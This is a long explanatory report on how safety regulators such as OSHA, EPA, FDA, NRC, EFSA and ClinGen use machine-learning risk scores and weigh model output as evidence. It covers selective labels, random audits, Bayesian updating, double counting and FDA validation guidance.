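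Another early study, *Machine-learned epidemiology (2018)*, tested a model that used people's web searches and locations to flag restaurants that might be making customers ill. Inspectors found 52.3% of the flagged restaurants unsafe, compared with 22.7% in routine inspections. But routine inspections cover every restaurant every 6 to 24 months, depending on the jurisdiction, and do not target likely offenders, so they are easier to outperform than an expert's choices.

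A more recent trial found little difference. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two sampling plans in Hangzhou, China, in October 2024. Officials drew up one plan unaided and the other with risk scores, which they could use to adjust the allocation of samples. The same team then took 100 batches of samples under each plan. The detection rate was 11% with the scores and 9% without. If both plans had a true rate of 10%, chance alone would produce a gap of at least two batches about 70% of the time, so the trial does not show that the scores helped.

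In tests on 2022 data, the underlying model classified 90% of cases correctly, where each case was one city in one month. But its published precision of 74% and combined score imply a recall of about 54%, so it missed nearly half of the high-risk cases.

A planned trial involving Clean Air Act inspections should provide more evidence on how inspectors use risk scores. *The Robot Made Me Do It*, a project from the winter 2026 funding round of the research network J-PAL, would give EPA inspectors access to a new model in stages. The researchers estimate that the model could almost double the rate at which inspectors detect violations. They plan to measure the effects on inspections and pollution, and to survey inspectors about whether the scores changed their beliefs and strategies.

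### Selective labels

Inspectors record violations only at the sites they visit, so a model trained on their records learns partly where the agency has looked in the past. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because only the cases someone chose to examine are labelled, here as "violation" or "no violation". The EPA model's data represented about 2% of hazardous waste sites. Even among large waste generators, a fifth of sites went without oversight between 2020 and 2024, according to an inspector general's finding reported by Borst (2026) in *Watchdog*.

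Suppose two factories are equally dangerous, and any visit to either has a 20% chance of finding a violation. Over ten years, inspectors visit the first factory ten times and the second once. The first then has an 89% chance of having at least one violation on its record, compared with 20% for the second. A model that treats past violations as a warning sign will usually rank the first factory higher. Inspectors will visit it again, and the gap in the records will grow.

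Inspectors also choose sites for reasons that the database doesn't record. An inspector might visit a small metal-plating shop because of a strong chemical smell and find a serious leak. If the records show only the shop's size and industry, the model may give high risk scores to small plating shops in general, even though the smell was the clue.

The violations a model learns from depend partly on which inspector recorded them. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model (2019)* found that the city's food inspectors differed in how often they cited critical violations. The model grouped inspectors by strictness and used the groups as predictors, so a restaurant could unfairly get a higher risk score because a strict inspector had visited it.

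Testing on old inspections does not solve these problems, because the test cases were selected in the same way. If experts have always considered a certain type of site too safe to visit, there are no inspection results for the model to learn from or for anyone to check its predictions against. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency (2018)* points out that without labels, the accuracy of both humans and machines is unknown.

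Workplaces in OSHA's survey reported their injuries whether or not anyone inspected them, so the researchers who ran the OSHA simulation could check predictions for uninspected workplaces. The Clean Water Act researchers had no such data, and their estimated gains include predicted violations at facilities that nobody had visited. The EPA's field test partly filled that gap for hazardous waste by sending inspectors to facilities the model selected. It measured what share of the facilities on each of two lists had violations, but it could not show how many violators both lists missed.

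### Random visits as a check

To estimate how many violations a ranking misses, an agency has to inspect some sites that the ranking would leave out. Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 sites, 50 of which have serious violations, and has enough staff for 100 visits a year. Suppose also that inspectors find every serious violation at the sites they visit, and that the ranking has a precision of 25%, meaning that a quarter of the sites it selects have serious violations.

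| Plan | Ranked visits | Random visits | Expected finds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All random | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| All ranked | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Mixed | 80 | 20 | about 21 |

Under the mixed plan, the agency finds 20 violators in its 80 ranked visits. That leaves 30 violators among the other 920 sites, so the agency finds 0.65 more on average in 20 random checks of those sites (20 × 30/920). Using 20 visits for random checks means it finds about four fewer violators a year.

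In return, the agency learns something about the sites that a fully ranked plan would leave unvisited. With only ranked visits, it would know of 25 violators and nothing certain about the 900 sites it did not visit. Without further assumptions, the true total could be anywhere from 25 to 925. *Hidden Tails (2026)* treats this kind of uncertainty mathematically. Selective observation leaves a range of possible risks, and collecting more outcomes narrows it.

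One year of random checks does very little to narrow down how many violators the ranking missed. The true number is 30, but each of the 20 checks represents 46 of the 920 sites, so finding one violator gives an estimate of 46. In about half of all years the checks find none, and the estimate is zero.

The agency therefore has to pool several years of random checks. After five years it will have made 100 checks and found about three violators, which gives an estimate of 28 missed sites. The 95% confidence interval still runs from about 6 to 78. Pooling assumes that the sites and the ranking have not changed much. An agency that retrains its model every year should therefore keep the old scores and check whether the new model would have flagged the violators that the random checks found.

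Agencies can also make more of their random checks at sites where a hidden violation would do the most harm. The estimate remains valid if every site has a known chance of selection and the agency weights the results accordingly. A violator found at a site with a one-in-50 chance of selection would count as 50 violators, and one found at a site with a one-in-ten chance would count as ten.

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), audits a stratified random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits taxpayers who look likely to owe more. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation (2022)* used past IRS audits to study whether a single algorithm could choose profitable audits and still give an accurate estimate for the whole population. Safety agencies face a similar choice, though a missed violation may lead to deaths rather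 than lost revenue. Finding fewer violations is therefore more serious, but so is not knowing what the ranking misses.

### Scores that reduce scrutiny

A regulator should ask for stronger evidence before using a risk score to reduce scrutiny than before using one to increase it, because a mistakenly low score may stay hidden until someone gets hurt, while the opposite mistake leads to an unnecessary visit.

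When the number of visits is fixed, extra scrutiny for one site usually means less for another. In the Hangzhou trial, the model gave fresh food stores a very low risk score. The plan made with the scores included no samples from these stores, while the officials' own plan allocated them 23 of its 100 batches. Those 23 batches were the trial's only check on the low score, so an agency that followed the scores instead of its own plan would have no such check.

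In May 2026 the FDA announced a milder reduction, a pilot of one-day assessments for facilities such as food and drug plants. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the visits were for "low risk facilities that our AI is identifying as low risk" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings*, 2026). The FDA's press release (2026) does not mention AI. It lists product type, earlier inspection results and operational characteristics among the selection criteria, and says the pilot excludes higher-risk or more complex facilities. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026) also says AI selects the facilities, and reports an FDA official's remark that an inspection driven entirely by AI remains theoretical.

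Human investigators make the visits and can extend them or widen their scope. By late April the FDA had completed about 46 assessments. Most ended with no action needed, and some ran past one day because investigators found something significant. FDA Law Blog's *One Day at a Time* (2026) notes that the clean results could mean that the AI selects well or that low-risk facilities are low-risk. They could also mean that a day is too short to find some problems.

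Suppose five of 100 selected facilities have a serious problem, and that full inspections would find four of them but one-day visits only two. The short visits would produce 98 clean results, three of them wrong. The FDA plans to use data from the pilot to develop its risk models. If a model treats a clean one-day visit as equal to a clean full inspection, it will rate those three facilities as safer than before, and they may get even less attention.

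The pilot reduces scrutiny if its one-day visits replace week-long inspections, but adds scrutiny if they go to plants that would otherwise have had no inspection that year. Makary said the aim was to do more inspections, and the FDA says the assessments will not replace standard inspections. The agency could test this by tracking whether the selected facilities wait longer for their next full inspection.

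The FDA planned to evaluate the pilot by how long visits lasted, how often investigators escalated them and how useful the findings were. None of these measures would reveal problems that a short visit missed. To find those, the agency would need to fully inspect a random share of the selected facilities and compare the results.

### Inspectors who depart from the list

Inspectors often have information that a model lacks, such as a recent complaint or a change of manager. If they can't act on it, the ranking has displaced their judgement, but letting them act on it may reduce the model's advantage.

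Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, studied a pilot in which a city department gave its restaurant inspectors lists from two algorithms. One used only each restaurant's average number of past violations, while the other used machine learning and added data from online reviews. Both predicted violations substantially better than the inspectors' usual approach, and the more complex one was little better than the simple one. But the inspectors often overrode the recommendations, which is the opposite of automation bias. They did so partly to serve other goals of the department, and their decisions did not improve overall, which shows that better predictions alone do not guarantee better inspections.

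The finding means that agencies should check whether overriding the list helps. It does not mean that inspectors should always follow the list, because a department may have good reasons to visit a lower-ranked restaurant that a count of violations does not capture, such as a promise to follow up on a complaint.

An agency cannot easily tell whether inspectors improve a list of high-risk sites by changing it, because nobody visits the sites they drop. Suppose inspectors replace 20 of the 100 sites on a list with their own choices and find violations at six of the new sites, a hit rate of 30%. This beats the list's average of 25%, but the fair comparison is with the 20 dropped sites, which might have had a hit rate of 10% or 50%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels (2026)* examines this situation, in which the person deciding sees information that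 the data omit, and derives only partial answers unless it makes further assumptions. An agency could get a direct answer by asking inspectors to record their reasons and then visiting a random half of the sites they drop.

### Firms that learn the score

Companies that know what raises their score can try to lower it without becoming safer. A factory might stop recording minor injuries, for example. The Stanford researchers also warned that facilities may relax their standards if they know an inspection is unlikely. They suggested inspecting some facilities at random and retraining the model from time to time.

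*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules (2026)* simulates this contest with firms that learn which behaviour benefits them. It records each firm's actual conduct separately from the signal that the regulator sees, because a firm can improve the signal without improving its conduct. One regulatory design it tests randomises the audit margins, which makes it harder for firms to stay just below a known threshold. The design also triggers action on evidence of harm, even if that evidence is noisy and partly delayed. Regulators could apply the second idea by comparing risk scores with hospital records or pollution readings that the firm does not control.

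OSHA's experience suggests that employers will not inevitably game risk scores. Workplaces just above the agency's injury cutoff were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. If managers had lowered their reported injury rates to avoid a visit, an unusual number of workplaces would have reported rates just under the cutoff, but Johnson and colleagues did not find this. Workplaces just above the cutoff also did not become safer when they faced a higher risk of inspection but were not inspected.

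Both results are probably partly due to firms knowing little about whether they were on the inspection list. The cutoffs usually changed from year to year and used injury rates from two years earlier, and OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived. Firms might respond quite differently to a published score.

An agency that keeps its scoring secret gives up some accountability. Conversable Economist suggests that regulators use machine learning to find out how much they could improve their targeting, then look for a simple rule they can explain that achieves most of that improvement. But a simple rule is easier to game, so the agency has to verify the data behind it. OSHA audited a random sample of the injury reports and imposed large fines for inaccurate ones. Each year it also added some workplaces to its inspection list because they had reported very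 low injury rates or had not responded.

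## How regulators grade and combine evidence

An inspector needs only a ranking to choose the next site, but to approve a medicine or change a reactor's licence, reviewers have to combine trial results, laboratory tests, operating records and calculations that differ in quality and sometimes disagree. Regulators and scientific bodies developed methods for this before machine learning was common, and reviewers now have to fit AI output into them.

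### Certainty ratings in medicine

The best-known grading system in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which expert panels use mainly to write clinical guidelines. The panels rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Each rating covers one outcome, so certainty about a drug's effects may be high for pain relief and very low for liver damage.

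A BMJ series set out the essentials of GRADE in 2025. *Core GRADE 1* explains that panels first define the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes. According to *Core GRADE 4*, randomised trials then start at high certainty and non-randomised studies at low. Panels lower the rating if the studies are prone to bias, disagree with each other, are imprecise, or only indirectly address the question. They also lower it if they suspect that unfavourable studies went unpublished, and a set of small, industry-funded studies should raise that suspicion. They can raise the rating of well-conducted non-randomised studies that show a large effect.

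Some of these steps involve value judgements. Under *Core GRADE 2* (2025), panels can judge precision against the smallest difference that patients would consider important. For example, a trial might find that a drug prevents 20 strokes per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 35. If patients would want at least 10 fewer strokes per 1,000, the interval includes effects too small to matter to them, so the panel lowers its certainty rating from high to moderate, but the rating stays high if they would accept three.

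Evidence on rare outcomes tends to get low ratings under this system. When there are far too few events, Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of questions and answers, allows panels to consider lowering the rating by three levels for imprecision alone, which would take a randomised trial's rating from high to very low. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) advise panels to generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. A low rating for evidence on a harm means that the studies can't settle how likely the harm is, not that it is unlikely.

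The starting levels in Core GRADE apply to studies that compare treatments. A computer prediction that a new molecule will damage the liver is not such a study, so a regulator who wants to use the prediction needs a method that also covers other kinds of evidence.

### Lines of evidence at EFSA

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, has a method for weighing and combining evidence. *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) describes three steps: assembling the evidence, weighing it and integrating it. The aim is to establish how strongly the evidence supports each possible answer to a scientific question.

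To decide whether an impurity in a food additive causes cancer, assessors might first sort the evidence into animal studies, bacterial tests and computer predictions. EFSA calls each group a line of evidence.

Regulators then weigh each line of evidence by its reliability and relevance. Reliability is how closely the information matches the truth about what it describes. Relevance is how much the information would help answer the question if it were completely reliable. A developer's accuracy figure covers only reliability. For example, software that correctly predicts the results of bacterial tests 95% of the time is reliable, but it has limited relevance to whether a chemical causes cancer, because bacteria do not get cancer.

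In the third step, assessors combine the lines of evidence, taking account of how consistent they are. Some lines can each answer the question alone, as when several experiments measure the same quantity, while others are useful only together. Assessors can't judge risk from a toxicity prediction without an estimate of how much of the impurity people eat, just as the proportional reporting ratio could not show how common a side effect was without the number of users. Assessors also consider what evidence is missing and whether anything else can substitute for it.

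EFSA lets assessors choose how to combine evidence. They may use professional judgement, criteria for establishing causes, rating scales or formal statistics, but they must document what they did, including what evidence they excluded and where they relied on expert judgement. Hardy and colleagues note that experts have always weighed evidence in EFSA's assessments, mostly without explaining how.

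They also tell assessors to report the range of answers that remain possible, preferably with probabilities. Assessors should reduce the range to a single answer only if decision-makers have agreed how much support is enough, because that choice involves risk management as well as science. Software that labels an impurity "toxic" or "not toxic" applies a built-in cut-off, which its developer has usually chosen. EFSA's principle implies that assessors should ask for the underlying score and let decision-makers set the cut-off.

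### Regulatory Guide 1.174

The NRC has long combined calculated risks with engineering judgement. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list the ways an accident could unfold at a plant, estimate how often each would happen and add up the results. The two main totals are the frequencies of core damage and of large early releases of radioactive material.

NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers operators of conventional water-cooled reactors who want to change the terms on which the NRC licensed their plant. A proposed change should:

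- comply with current regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption;
- be consistent with defence in depth;
- keep sufficient safety margins;
- increase risk by a small amount at most;
- come with a plan for monitoring its effects.

The calculated risk mainly addresses the fourth principle. For core damage, the NRC's guidelines are:

| Calculated increase per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
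|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, normally without requiring the plant's total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. The NRC deliberately leaves both sets of limits imprecise, and its staff examine a request more closely as the result approaches a limit.

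Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to disaster. The plant should withstand hazards, prevent core damage if something goes wrong, contain the radioactive material if the core is damaged, and be sited so that people nearby can shelter or leave. The main reason for keeping these layers, whatever a PRA shows, is that analysts cannot include failures they don't know about.

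In the earlier example, an operator wanted to test its emergency diesel generators less often. Suppose it calculates that this would raise the core damage frequency by 4 in 10 million per reactor-year, well within the first row of the table. A reviewer would still want to know whether contaminated fuel could disable both generators and go unnoticed for longer, because the second generator is the backup for the first. The NRC might approve the change if the plant tested the two at different times and reported every failed start.

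A machine-learning model could supply the generators' failure rate for this calculation. The more a decision depends on a PRA, the more the NRC expects of it. The FDA considers something similar, which it calls model influence, when it assesses a model's credibility. The operator also has to address three types of uncertainty. The failure rate may be wrong (parameter uncertainty), the way analysts represent something like human error may be wrong (model uncertainty), and the analysis may leave things out (completeness uncertainty). The guide gives the example of organisational performance, which analysts cannot yet include explicitly, so a badly managed plant could have the same calculated risk as a well-managed one.

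Under the guide, no individual analysis is "sufficient in and of itself", as with the finding of reasonable assurance. In principle, that includes an AI output.

### The NRC's 2026 proposals

NRC still lists the 2018 version of Regulatory Guide 1.174 as the latest, but the rules around it are changing. An executive order of May 2025 required the agency to revise its regulations wholesale. On 1 July, NRC (2026) announced the resulting licensing proposal, the 553-page document mentioned earlier. The agency's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviewed the proposal in a letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Two of the proposed changes would give calculated frequencies more influence.

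One proposal would let operators use risk calculations to show that they may make a change without asking the NRC first. The change would have to raise the core damage frequency by less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year, and the cumulative figure would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. Operators would still have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins.

Imprecise risk limits work only when someone at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews the case. Regulatory Guide 1.174 already tells operators who approve their own changes to treat its guidelines as firm limits. But firm limits allow small increases in risk to add up. If only the numerical limits applied, a plant that started at half the cumulative limit could make 100 changes, each just under the limit for a single change, before reaching the cumulative one. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that relying directly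 on probabilistic risk assessments raises questions about their quality, their uncertainty and the effect of later updates, but it considered the approach consistent with decades of practice.

The other change would set frequency thresholds for the events that operators must analyse. Operators would generally not need to evaluate events that start an accident less than once in a million reactor-years. Draft guidance applies the thresholds to the upper 95% confidence bound on the frequency, so an operator could not dismiss an event just because the best estimate of its frequency was low. The committee suggested adding limits on consequences, since risk depends on them as well as on frequency. It also questioned a statement in the draft that plants complying with the existing rules inherently have adequate defence in depth. The committee said this is true of the large water-cooled reactors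 for which the NRC wrote the rules, but not evidently true of new designs with little operating experience.

The committee supported the proposal overall but warned that its breadth and speed could leave contradictions. The proposal is one of several changes in 2026. According to Newsroom America, the NRC also proposed in September to add risk-informed flexibility for existing plants and new applicants. NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026), issued in June, endorses an industry method for evaluating plant changes. In August, the agency published draft guidance on comprehensive risk metrics.

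The NRC has also finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use results from demonstration reactors that the Departments of Energy and War built (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Applicants must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. In EFSA's terms, they must show that the data are relevant as well as reliable.

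### How far a flag should move an estimate

None of these methods gives a formula for how much one new piece of evidence should change a reviewer's estimate. Probability theory does:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how likely the hazard seemed before the new evidence, and the posterior odds describe how likely it seems afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hazard is real than if it is not.

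Say an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a pattern in a plant's maintenance records reflects a real hazard. A model then flags the pattern. In tests, the model flagged 90% of real hazards (its recall) and 10% of harmless patterns (its false-positive rate), so the likelihood ratio is 90/10 = 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 gives posterior odds of 9 to 19, which is a probability of 9/28, or about 32%.

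If the model does not flag the pattern, the likelihood ratio is 10/90, or 1/9. The odds fall to 1 to 171, a probability of about 0.6%. The same results appear if the engineer imagines 1,000 such patterns:

| | Real hazard | Harmless | Total | Share that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 | 0.6% |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

The flag makes the hazard about six times as likely, raising its probability to 32%, but the hazard is still probably not real. That probability is ample reason to examine the records, but not a good reason to shut down a reactor.

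The answer depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.1%, the same flag implies only a 0.9% chance of a real hazard, and with a prior of 20% it implies a 69% chance. The answer also depends on error rates that the agency may not know well. If the model's true recall were 50%, a pattern it did not flag would have a 2.8% chance of being a real hazard, nearly five times the calculated figure. This is another reason to be more cautious about relying on a model when it does not flag a pattern than when it does.

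### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a second model with the same error rates also flags the pattern. If its errors are independent of the first model's, the engineer can multiply the odds by 9 again, which gives 81 to 19, or a probability of 81%.

But the second model may have learned from the same records, or even used the first model's score as an input. If it always repeats the first model's answer, its flag adds no information and the probability stays at 32%. An engineer who multiplied anyway would think the hazard was very probably real when it was probably not.

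Most pairs of models fall between these extremes. How much the second model adds depends on how it performs on cases the first has already flagged. If it flags 95% of the real hazards among them and 50% of the false alarms, its likelihood ratio is 95/50 = 1.9 instead of 9, and the probability rises from 32% to 47%. An agency can measure how often the models share false alarms by running the second model on the first one's known false alarms. Separate accuracy figures for the two models would not show this.

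The engineer's prior can also cause double counting. If the 5% already reflected a run of failed starts, and the model flagged the pattern because of those same failures, multiplying by 9 would count them twice. The engineer should either set the prior without looking at the records or ask what the model found that they had not already considered.

Nuclear analysts met a version of this problem before machine learning. Suppose an accident occurs only if two valves of the same design both fail, and analysts think the design's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. Both valves share whichever rate is true, so the joint failure rate is the average of the two possible joint rates, or 1.8 in 10,000. Multiplying the average failure rate of 1% by itself gives only 1 in 10,000. The NRC calls this shared uncertainty the state-of-knowledge correlation, and expects operators to include it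 or show that it makes no difference to the decision.

### ClinGen's calibration of computer predictions

Medical genetics has gone further than most fields in turning machine scores into graded evidence. To decide whether a rare variant in a patient's gene causes disease, laboratories combine evidence such as family history, experiments and software predictions of whether the variant damages a protein. Guidelines from 2015 treated all such predictions as "supporting" evidence, the weakest level, whatever the score.

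The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a US-funded programme that sets standards in the field, replaced that rule with measured thresholds. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) tested 13 tools on variants that experts had already classified as harmful or benign. It excluded variants that developers had used to train the tools, since a tool would do unrealistically well on those.

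For each score, the researchers looked at variants with similar scores and estimated how likely such a variant was to be harmful. This is more informative than one likelihood ratio for every score above a cut-off, because a variant that barely passes would otherwise get credit for the accuracy of much higher scores. They assumed that 4.4% of variants were harmful before considering the score. To be cautious, they set each threshold where the lower confidence bound met the required level, not just the best estimate. For a widely used tool called REVEL, which scores variants from 0 to 1, the results were:

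| Strength of evidence for harm | Minimum likelihood ratio | REVEL score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supporting | 2.4 | 0.644 to 0.773 |
| Moderate | 5.8 | 0.773 to 0.932 |
| Strong | 33.5 | 0.932 or higher |
| Very strong | 1,124 | Not reached |

Each minimum is the square of the one before it, so two independent pieces of supporting evidence count as much as one moderate piece. The maintenance flag in the earlier example has a ratio of 9, so it would count as moderate.

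One piece of strong evidence is not enough to classify a genetic variant as harmful. A likelihood ratio of 33.5 raises the probability of harm from 4.4% to 61%, but laboratories need at least 90% to call a variant "likely pathogenic". They have to find other evidence to reach that threshold, so a high score alone cannot replace the expert who makes the classification.

ClinGen also limits double counting. Laboratories should choose one tool in advance instead of running several and reporting the most convincing score. Agreement between tools often adds little evidence because some are built from others (REVEL, for example, combines the scores of 13). Tools also tend to rate a variant as harmful if it falls in a critical region of a protein, and laboratories can count that location as separate evidence. ClinGen therefore caps the combined weight of the two at "strong".

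In 2025 Bergquist and colleagues used the same method to calibrate three newer tools, including Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, and found that all three could provide strong evidence of harm for some variants. An agency that adopted this approach could add new models without rewriting its rules for combining evidence, because the levels of evidence stay the same and only the thresholds change with each tool.

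### Too few accidents to calibrate against

ClinGen could calibrate its tools because experts had already classified thousands of variants, but nuclear regulators have almost no core damage accidents to calibrate against.

Experience without accidents is also weak evidence about very low frequencies. If a fleet of 94 reactors runs for ten years without core damage, the 95% upper limit on the core damage rate is about 3 divided by 940 reactor-years, or 1 in 313 per reactor-year. That is about 32 times the NRC's guideline of 1 in 10,000. The fleet would have to run for about 320 years without core damage to meet the guideline on experience alone, and the reactors would change in that time.

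A regulator can calibrate a model against more common events, such as generators that fail to start. But it then needs a PRA to connect those failures to core damage, and it cannot calibrate the PRA's assumptions in the same way. Calibration is more promising in parts of medicine regulation. Chemists have tested thousands of compounds for DNA damage in bacteria, so an agency could grade a model that predicts the results of that test much as ClinGen grades REVEL. The agency would have far fewer known outcomes for grading a model that predicts a fatal reaction affecting one patient in 50,000.

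A laboratory that classifies a variant also usually has no stake in the answer, unlike a company that chooses which model to submit with its application. Laboratories use the ClinGen method to answer a purely factual question, whereas regulators making a licensing decision must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Should regulators combine evidence numerically?

Supporters of numerical methods argue that words hide disagreement. Two reviewers may both call a hazard "possible" and put its probability at about a third, but one used a prior of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 50, while the other used a prior of 20% and a ratio of 2. If a new test shows that the ratio is 5, the first reviewer's estimate should fall to about 5% and the second's should rise to 56%. Without the numbers, neither would know that they had disagreed about both the plant and the model. Hardy and colleagues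 similarly prefer numerical conclusions because they consider verbal ones ambiguous.

Explicit assumptions are also easier to correct. An earlier version of the genetics framework used a prior of 10%, under which strong evidence needed a likelihood ratio of 18.7. When Pejaver and colleagues estimated the prior at 4.4%, the required ratio rose to 33.5. A panel could not have recalculated the threshold this way if it had written only that high scores were "quite convincing".

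The main objection is that a precise result can rest on a guessed prior. ClinGen could estimate its prior from a large population of variants, but nobody can do that for the first reactor of a new design. Regulators can obtain a prior through structured expert elicitation, in which several specialists give estimates under set rules, but that prior is still a judgement.

Unmodelled failures are a more serious problem. Suppose a PRA puts the core damage frequency at 1 in a million per reactor-year. If there is a 1% chance that the analysts missed a mechanism that causes core damage once in 1,000 reactor-years, the expected frequency is about 11 in a million. About 10 of those 11 come from the possible missed mechanism, whose probability no one can calculate. Making the original PRA more precise would barely change the total, but another layer of protection might reduce it.

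Adding everything into one total can also hide trade-offs that a regulator would reject. When operators bundle several changes together, the NRC does not let them offset a higher risk from fairly common events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a lower risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes, even if the total risk does not rise. This makes sense partly because analysts usually know much less about the rare events.

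Qualitative judgement has its own weaknesses. Reviewers can count evidence twice by treating agreement between two models as extra support when both rely on the same evidence. They can also give a favoured study more weight without saying so, which makes the weighting hard for an applicant to challenge.

Numbers are therefore easiest to justify where an agency can check them against known outcomes, as ClinGen did. Where it can't, a calculation can still show which assumptions matter. If changing the prior from 1% to 5% would reverse a decision, the reviewers need to investigate the prior, even if they have a more accurate model. The NRC expects operators to test the main assumptions in a PRA this way, and to consider extra protection or monitoring if a reasonable alternative assumption would push the result past the guideline.

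## How much validation a model needs before its output counts

Before anyone can check a model against known outcomes, they have to decide which outcomes matter and how good the results must be. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a method for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its main principle is that a model needs more validation when a decision depends heavily on it and when a wrong decision would do serious harm.

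The FDA issued this guidance as a draft in January 2025 and does not appear to have finalised it. Drug Discovery News lists it as pending, and Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, also call it a draft. Even a final version would only make recommendations, but the guidance indicates what FDA reviewers will probably ask. They see many submissions that use AI. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's drug centre had experience with over 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, has since put the number at more than 800.

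### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that they can go home.

1. Define the question, which here is who can safely go home after a dose.
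2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence will help answer the question. For Drug A there is no other evidence.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.
4. Write a plan for establishing that the model is credible enough for this use.
5. Carry out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA.
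6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The result applies only to the stated use. A company that validated the Drug A model for trial participants could not assume it would work for older patients with several diseases.

### One model, two levels of risk

Model influence is how much the model's output contributes compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer would cause, whether or not the company used a model. The FDA rates the Drug A model high on both, because its output alone determines who goes home, and a participant sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

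Adding a laboratory test would change the rating even if the model stayed the same. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction. A model with 90% recall identifies 45 of them, and the other five go home. The company then adds a blood test before discharge that detects four out of five developing reactions.

| | Model alone | Model and blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Model influence | High | Low |
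| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |
| Reactions at home | 5 | 1 |

Without the blood test, the model would have to identify 49 of the 50 to achieve the same result. That is a recall of 98%, which is also much harder to prove. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, the company needs to test the model on at least 29 real reactions, and the model must identify them all. To show 98%, it needs at least 149, again with no misses, and that may be more than have ever occurred. The blood test could therefore be the only practical way to make the plan safe enough.

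But the backup has to catch the model's mistakes. If the model and the blood test tend to miss the same unusual patients, more than one of the five will still have a reaction at home.

The FDA's other example shows how a backup can catch some mistakes but not others. A manufacturer uses cameras and AI to check the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, and staff also measure a sample from each batch. The FDA rates the consequence of an error as high, the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium. If a faulty nozzle underfilled a fifth of the batch and staff measured 20 vials, they would have a 99% chance of finding at least one bad vial. But if the fault affected only one vial in 200, the chance would be about 10%. The low influence rating makes sense for widespread faults, but the model is nearly the only protection against isolated ones.

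### Testing the model

Most of the work is in the fourth step, where the company describes the model, explains where its data came from, and tests it on data not used to develop it, such as data from a different clinical trial or health system. Every performance figure should have a confidence interval. If a person will use the model's output, the company should test the person and the model together. IntuitionLabs, a software company, gives the example of AIM-NASH, an AI tool for assessing liver biopsies that leaves pathologists responsible for the final interpretation. The test should therefore measure how accurate pathologists are when they use the tool.

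The FDA doesn't set a single performance threshold for all models. It wants stricter criteria for high-risk models and expects companies to discuss them with the agency early. A single threshold would make little sense, because a recall of 90% might be plenty for the Drug A model when it is used alongside a blood test and far too low without one. But this flexibility lets companies argue for whatever standard their model meets, so they should agree on the criteria before they see the results.

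If the model falls short at the seventh step, the company can test it more rigorously, add development data, change the modelling approach or add controls that reduce the risk. It can also reduce the model's influence by bringing in other evidence, as with the blood test. Otherwise it must revise or abandon the proposed use.

Some companies may not be able to complete the fourth step. RAPS reports that BIO, a biotechnology industry group, told the FDA that drug companies often lack full access to the models they use from outside vendors. BIO suggested that the FDA find ways to get the information it needs while protecting vendors' trade secrets. That would help reviewers, but a company that can't examine the model it relies on will still struggle to explain why a prediction is wrong.

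### ICH M15 and the joint principles

EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) already covers models that predict, for example, how a drug moves through the body or how its effect depends on the dose, and it lists machine learning among the methods. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree common technical standards. The final guideline took effect in the EU on 23 July 2026, and FDA has announced a final US version.

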